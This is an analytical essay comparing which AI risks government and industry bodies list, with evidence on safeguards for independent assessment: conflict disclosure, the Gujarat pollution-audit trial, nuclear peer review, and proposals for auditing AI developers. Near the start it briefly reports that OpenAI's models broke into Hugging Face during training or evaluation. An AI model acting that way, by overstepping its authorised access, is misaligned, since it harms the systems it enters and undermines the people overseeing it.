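Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't easily stop it, is on every list but CAISSI's, five in all, if "model control" in PCAST's questions has its usual meaning. NIST describes CAISSI's focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those are only examples, and CAISSI's recent work goes beyond them. NIST says it includes key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced models, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. NIST is also taking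 comments until February 22, 2027 on CAISSI's draft guide to measuring uplift, so the halt in publishing that the Associated Press reported in November either didn't cover guidance or has since eased.

Jobs are a main item only in the International AI Safety Report. PCAST's questions omit them, despite the council's announced focus on American workers.

None of the six lists has discrimination, privacy or concentration of power as a main item. The EU code mentions all three in a longer set of examples that developers should consider when looking for further systemic risks. They rank lower than the code's four main risks because developers must always assess those four but judge for themselves whether any of the others apply.

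Whether manipulation is listed as a risk depends more clearly on the body. UK AISI, the International AI Safety Report and the EU code all include some form of it, but neither American government list does, and it is not one of the Forum's main categories. Membership can't easily explain the difference, since officials staff both CAISI and UK AISI.

### Two lists that became shorter

The two editions of the International AI Safety Report offer a better comparison than any two bodies do, because the list of risks changed even though Bengio chaired both editions and academics wrote most of both. The first edition, in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, market concentration, copyright and the environment. The second, in 2026, has none of these because it limited its scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. The narrower scope was defensible, since the UN's new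 panel could take up wider questions, but readers who saw only the 2026 edition might conclude that the experts did not think bias important.

The EU code also dropped a risk from its compulsory list. Its first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but by the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to the optional list. Comparing drafts in this way makes it possible to test a claim that a risk was excluded. Developers had their own workshops with the drafters, which campaigners objected to, and a shorter compulsory list saves developers work.

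But there is also a legal reason for the change. Under the EU's AI Act, systemic risks have to come from the special abilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can reject job applicants because of their race. Another part of the Act covers AI used in hiring, so the code's gap isn't a gap in the law as a whole. On the earlier checklist, the drafting history shows contact with companies and a change they would have liked, but the legal reason explains the change about equally well. Companies' written comments on the second draft could help distinguish company influence from the legal explanation.

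### Why the lists can't show that membership matters

The bodies differ in many ways at once. For example, only one lists risks to jobs, and that body is mostly academic, has a broad remit, does no classified work and reviews research instead of testing models. Any of these four traits could be the reason, and we can't tell which from a single case.

A body's remit is probably the most important influence on which risks it names. The Frontier Model Forum exists to address severe risks to public safety and national security, and its members belong to other trade associations that handle privacy and employment law. Its silence on jobs is therefore weak evidence that its members want the subject ignored. CAISI's partners also reflect its remit. NIST describes a task force on testing AI for national security that had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. The members it names include the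 Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The Labor Department is not among them, which is unsurprising given the task force's focus on national security.

Legal powers affect which risks a body names. The European Commission can demand information from developers, so a risk on the EU list creates work for them, and lawyers argue over the wording. Including a risk in the International AI Safety Report creates no duty for anyone, so it is easier to add more.

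The published lists may be incomplete because some of the bodies' work is secret. CAISSI can test models in classified settings, and Forum members share information about threats with each other in confidence. Either body may work on a danger that it never mentions in public.

The bodies are also less separate than they appear in the table. UK AISI hosts the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, so their agreement on cyberattacks is weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would be. A proper test of whether composition matters would give two panels the same remit, evidence and deadline, and vary only the members.

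### What companies and universities publish

Bodies that review research depend on what researchers choose to study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, using a public research database and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to assign each to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

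Companies concentrated their safety research on alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) and testing. Work on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues write that only academics now give it attention, but that claim may be too strong because their charts leave out small groups of papers.

A separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers looked for harms that arise once people are using a product. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table shows matching papers as a share of each group's total output, with credit for joint papers split among the authors' institutions.

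| Topic | Company papers found | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Medical use | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| False or inaccurate answers | 24 | 16 | 8 |

Universities published on misinformation at almost three times the companies' rate, but companies published on inaccurate answers at twice the universities' rate. Customers complain about inaccurate answers, so the companies' greater attention to them fits the finding in health research that sponsors favour topics connected with what they sell. The first three rows fit that finding less well, because AI companies would also like to sell to hospitals and banks. Both groups published very little on persuasion and addiction, with no real difference between them.

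With only eight or nine company papers in a table row, a few misclassified ones would change the result. The search terms were also crude. "Phishing" counted as misinformation, and a paper on unemployment would match none of the categories, so the study doesn't measure research on jobs. Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and their data lacked one of OpenAI's most cited alignment papers. Published papers are also an imperfect guide to what companies study, since companies can choose not to publish unwelcome results. The researchers belong to a project that campaigns for AI companies to disclose more, and the paper recommends the same.

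The study attributes the pattern to commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes, but it measures neither. That philosophy would be an example of what Kwak called "plain old ideology", and researchers who held it would probably choose the same topics at a university.

The imbalance could still affect an assessment. Company papers in the sample averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, so a committee that starts with the best-known work will read much more about alignment than about AI in hospitals.

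### Whether companies gain from talk of catastrophe

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use safety techniques, including evaluations and alignment, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. They argue that tools for protecting privacy or reducing bias can similarly help a company place its handling of data outside existing rules. Their theory predicts that companies will prefer risks they can manage themselves, with tests of their own design, whether those risks are catastrophes or everyday harms. Concentration of power should then be the subject companies welcome least, because retraining a model doesn't make its developer smaller.

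The Forum's list, the large share of company research on alignment and testing, and the September 2026 accord all fit this prediction. In the accord, President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reported that as of early November his administration had not said how it would check compliance. The EU code fits poorly because the same catastrophic risks come with legal duties there. OpenAI's September request for tests that models must pass before deployment also fits poorly, although a company may ask for a rule it expects to help write.

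Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for strict limits on AI, holds nearly the opposite view. He told the Guardian in May 2024 that industry lobbying had helped shift attention from human extinction to a broad range of lesser harms, delaying strict regulation. Acting on the worst risks might mean stopping development, whereas a company can respond to a privacy complaint by adding new settings to its product. If he is right, bodies close to industry would tend to leave out loss of control or give it little prominence in a long list of risks.

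The lists mostly contradict him. The Forum names autonomous behaviour as one of only three main categories, and the longest list comes from a mostly academic group. Statements by individuals support him more, such as Sacks's complaint of a panic and Huang's opposition to state regulation of AI. PCAST's questions do include model control, but officials chose to include it, and they were not trying to flatter the companies. The task force's leaders told the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan.

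Companies and investors in the AI industry have different interests, though both theories treat them as one. A developer that has spent years building tests for dangerous abilities gains from rules that require such tests. A chip maker or an investor with shares in a hundred start-ups mainly loses if development slows.

Another, simpler explanation is that security risks come first because they are the gravest. If so, bodies should agree whatever their membership, as they do on cyberattacks and biological weapons. But people dispute which risks are gravest. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the greatest immediate risk may be the disruption of people's agency and dignity as workers. It cites research in which freelance postings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, though a fall in freelance postings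 doesn't show how many people lost their livelihoods. The paper adds that people whose work nobody needs may lose influence over institutions, which would make unemployment partly a problem of control.

Ease of measurement explains some cases that severity doesn't. Loss of control could be worse than any cyberattack, but it is much harder to demonstrate in a test, and only the institute told to study "demonstrable" risks leaves it off its list. Risks to jobs appear on the lists of bodies whose experts review evidence gathered after release. Discrimination is the strongest evidence against this explanation. A tester can give an unreleased model 1,000 pairs of job applications, each pair differing only in the applicant's name, and compare the scores within hours. If ease of testing decided the agenda, discrimination would be near the top of both institutes' lists, but in Britain a minister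 removed it.

Governments may have their own reasons to put security first. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an opinion article, argues that an administration which treats American leadership in AI as a matter of national security can call any slowdown dangerous. That motive would explain the attention to Chinese models, but not why European bodies with no such lead to protect name the same main threats. National security can also be grounds for restricting American AI, as in June, when export controls, a national security power, took two of Anthropic's models offline.

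PCAST's report could help decide between these views, because Google and Meta belong to the Forum, and Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg sit on the council. If the council plays down loss of control while the Forum still treats it as a main risk, Tegmark's theory will look stronger for executives who advise a president than for their own companies' safety staff. If the council ranks loss of control high but recommends only voluntary standards, that will fit Yew and Judge's view better.

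## Rules that protect independence and the evidence for them

Most rules that protect independence take effect only after somebody has written the body's remit, which probably matters more than its membership. The rules limit who may vote, who pays the assessors and who checks the results. Several work fairly well, but a body could follow them all and still examine only the risks its sponsor or members had picked.

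### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, because a member only has to fill in a form. It is meant to let readers allow for a conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on such conflicts rely on disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the idea with jars of coins. Some participants saw a jar briefly from a distance, received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it up close, and then guessed its value. They earned more if their guesses were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high.

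Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew trusted the advice less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with $17 for those who didn't know, and were less accurate.

Disclosure can lead to more biased advice for two likely reasons. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel that having given fair warning entitles them to push their own interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

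Later experiments differ on how often this happens. In some, feedback, penalties and professional norms seemed to reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has a stake in defending the original result, but the point is good, because a scientist with a conflict may sincerely believe a biased conclusion. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers a reputation to protect and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse. They also suggest that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but a government usually commissions only one committee.

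Committee members differ a lot from the advisers in these experiments, because they have to argue with colleagues who know the subject and officials can ask their own staff to check a report. Even so, a reader who learns that a member owns AI shares doesn't know which sentences to distrust, or by how much. Disclosure is most useful when somebody acts on it, for example by keeping the member out of a decision.

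Recusal protects a committee's independence, but the committee loses the recused member's expertise. There is little evidence that recusal changes decisions. Lurie and colleagues found that it would not have reversed any majority on the FDA's drug committees. It also can't undo a member's earlier influence on the agenda.

### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence for any of these safeguards comes from a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, of a system in which companies no longer chose or paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

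Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke. But each plant hired its own auditor and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

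The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them came under a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
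4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If an auditor invented the results at ten plants and each plant had a separate 20% chance of a recheck, the chance of at least one recheck would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with measured pollution under both systems.

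| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

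About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator rarely closed a plant that was slightly over a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution partly because the regulator was willing to act on them.

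Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. They tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how well random assignment would work without rechecks. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. In a longer trial, auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

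It is less clear how much of this would apply to a new technology such as AI. A second engineer can check the first one's work by testing the same chimney, but no instrument measures the probability that an AI model will help someone start an epidemic. Two honest testers may disagree about that probability, and paying them to match each other could penalise the one who had noticed a new danger.

Random assignment also requires enough assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments should perhaps last longer than a year when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about the client.

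The trial also did not change how risks were chosen. Regulations fixed the list of pollutants that auditors had to measure, so an honest auditor could have followed the list without testing for a toxic dye that was not on it. The Health Effects Institute similarly keeps its sponsors from choosing researchers, but someone must still decide what to study.

### Public-interest members

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a safeguard that could affect the choice of risks. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, they argued that regulators and companies often get better results by cooperating than by fighting, but that cooperation also makes it easier for companies to capture the regulator. They proposed adding a public-interest group, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group would have the right to see all the information the regulator had,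 take part in negotiations with the company, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

The rights to a seat, to the data and to go to court work best together. A consumer group with a seat but no data can't tell that a company's worst test result is missing from a draft. If the group has the data but can't go to court, it can complain, but officials may ignore it. Most advisory committees can't prosecute anyone, so the nearest equivalent for them would probably be a right to publish a dissent or to force a vote on adding a risk.

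With equal access, more people see secrets and may leak them, and negotiations take longer. A small group may also face the information overload that Wagner described.

A company can capture the public-interest group too, by funding it or offering its staff better jobs. The group may also exaggerate the danger that brings in its donations. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the seat contestable, so that a rival could replace a group that had grown too friendly with industry. But if a minister decides who wins the seat, the minister gains political control over it. Their case also rests mainly on game theory, which uses mathematics to study how people respond to one another's choices. Tripartism has not been tested in a trial comparable to the one in Gujarat.

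Public governors outnumber industry representatives on the board of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes worries about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of their own. Suppose a board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. If two of the public members take consulting work from the industry, people with industry ties outnumber the others 12 to 10, even though the board still formally has a public majority.

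### How nuclear operators inspect each other

Companies can also inspect one another. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

A team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants visits each plant about every two years, traditionally for about two weeks. They watch control-room crews, inspect equipment, interview workers and compare what they find with INPO's standards. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and tells the industry's chief executives the results in private. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought embarrassment in front of other executives was one of its main sources of power.

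Three outside pressures give operators more reason to listen:

- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut a reactor.
- A mutual insurer owned by the operators requires INPO membership and takes the scores into account when it sets premiums.
- After a very expensive accident, federal law makes every operator contribute to the compensation, up to more than $150 million for each reactor.

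The third pressure formalises a danger operators already faced, since the NRC imposed costly new requirements on the whole industry after Three Mile Island.

The case of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, suggests how much the regulator matters. INPO's reviewers criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote a scathing letter about the utility's management, and this peer pressure helped remove its two top executives soon afterwards.

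Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and there was no comparison group. Peer reviewers can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage in time.

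Secrecy is the main drawback of peer review. Operators speak more freely because INPO keeps its plant reviews private, but people who live near a plant can't read them. In 1992 an appeals court let the NRC withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

The industry also chooses what INPO examines. This causes fewer problems than it might elsewhere, because operators and the public both want to prevent reactor meltdowns. INPO is little help on questions where they disagree, such as where to bury nuclear waste.

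### The White House accord and self-regulation for AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that it calls for internal controls to track models' abilities in sensitive areas such as biology and to stop models from launching cyberattacks. An external auditor is to check the controls, and a committee of each company's board is to read the auditor's reports. The companies are also to meet regularly to set safety standards. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text leaves room for turning these steps into law later.

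If each company picks and pays its own auditor, as the accord appears to allow, the arrangement will resemble the old system in Gujarat. A well-known audit firm has more reputation to lose than a small environmental one, but Duflo and colleagues note that reputation has not always kept American financial auditors reliable.

Trump also expected peer pressure among the companies to work. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." A self-regulatory organisation, which Clayton may let the companies set up, would be the natural place for this policing. The nuclear industry offers a way to test whether such peer pressure works.

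| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every American operator | Six signatories |
| Competition | Mostly regional monopolies when INPO began | Direct rivals |
| Regulator | Can shut a reactor | No general licensing power, though officials have restricted particular models |
| Insurance | Premiums reflect peer scores | No comparable shared insurer |
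| Shared liability | Every operator helps pay for a very large accident | None in the accord |
| Worst outcome | Agreed | Disputed |

The comparison mostly weakens the case for the AI proposal. An engineer from one utility could help another without losing customers to it, but a Google engineer inspecting OpenAI's next model would learn a competitor's secrets. A developer that delays a release on its peers' advice may also lose business to non-members, including Chinese companies whose models anyone can download.

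AI developers share some risk, because a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict rules for all of them. The June export controls also showed that the government can take models offline. But those controls applied to only one company and gave its rivals a commercial opportunity, whereas all nuclear operators would share the bill for an accident.

#### Who would set the standards

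According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, the six companies, left to themselves, would probably measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyber operations, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. Civil society groups would probably care more about harms such as leaks of personal information. The article proposes that these groups nominate an organisation to tell the companies which harms the groups consider worst. Public-interest groups would also join the new body as advisers, together with banks, health-care companies and government laboratories. If the companies rejected their advice, the advisers could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

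This is one of the few proposals that deal directly with the choice of risks. It resembles tripartism but is weaker, because the groups could advise on standards but not enforce the law. The appeal also depends on an overseer chosen by the White House task force, so a group worried about job losses would be appealing to an official whose government had left jobs out of PCAST's questions. The task force plans to consult consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Those consulted could suggest risks but would have no right to see companies' test results.

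Two earlier plans took FINRA as their model. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body with a board of independent technical experts, industry funding and federal oversight. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required before a model's release in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

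The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped draft the other plan, for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting standards. Banks fear cyberattacks, so they would be a useful check on developers that played down the risk of hacking. They have much less reason to ask about discrimination in lending, because they might be responsible for it.

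The July article from the Council on Foreign Relations proposes funding different jobs separately. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, but not for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would protect the choice of risks better than a single fund for everything, but it requires a source of what the article calls "neutral, non-industry money."

Accounting offers an example of an industry body that became more independent. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recounts that the profession's organisations set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of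 public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards.

Gadinis wants something similar for AI, with outside auditors checking each developer against a written standard. His history suggests that the change is hard to achieve, since the industry's club lasted 28 years and gave way under pressure from a regulator. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, is more cautious, concluding from finance that self-regulators can fill a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

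Gadinis argues that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. That is a good reason to keep the standards board outside the government. But American law doesn't let a private body with legal power over companies operate without government supervision. In 2024 an appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that could stop a release might need similar supervision, and its supervisors would answer to the President. Even if they could only veto appointments, they could still reject a candidate because they disagreed about which risks matter.

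### A clearinghouse to assign AI auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to applying the Gujarat reforms to AI. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Participating developers could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work.

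The proposal would also put the auditing firms under direct government oversight. Its four main recommendations do not include rechecks, but the overseers could add them. This would be worthwhile because Duflo and colleagues thought higher pay would have changed little without monitoring. A second team could repeat a sample of tests on the same version of a model, which would expose invented results and careless work even where experts disagreed about the danger.

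The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan. Developers with good safety records have the most to gain from joining, and one that expects a bad report can stay out unless customers, insurers or the law require an audit. In a Tech Policy Press article, supporters of another shared fund say an independent nonprofit should run it, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. This would make the auditors more independent of federal officials, but it would not make any developer join.

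Accreditation would give the clearinghouse some influence over which risks are assessed. If its minimum standards required a test for discrimination, every accredited auditor would need to know how to run one. If the standards covered only hacking and biological weapons, assigning auditors neutrally would produce more trustworthy answers about those two risks but none about the others. The people who write the standards would therefore need at least as much protection from companies and officials as the auditors would.

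### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers covered by the law can't avoid a bad report by declining to join a scheme. But compulsory audits can still be inaccurate. Gujarat's old audits were compulsory, and auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The Gujarat trial suggests that Illinois should watch closely who selects the auditors and whether anyone repeats their tests.

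A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with detailed public rules, but AI has few comparable settled standards. An AI auditor may therefore have to rely heavily on the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself. The auditor could still discover that the developer had skipped a test it promised to run. But a developer could also pass the audit by following a framework that omitted a risk that later hurt people.
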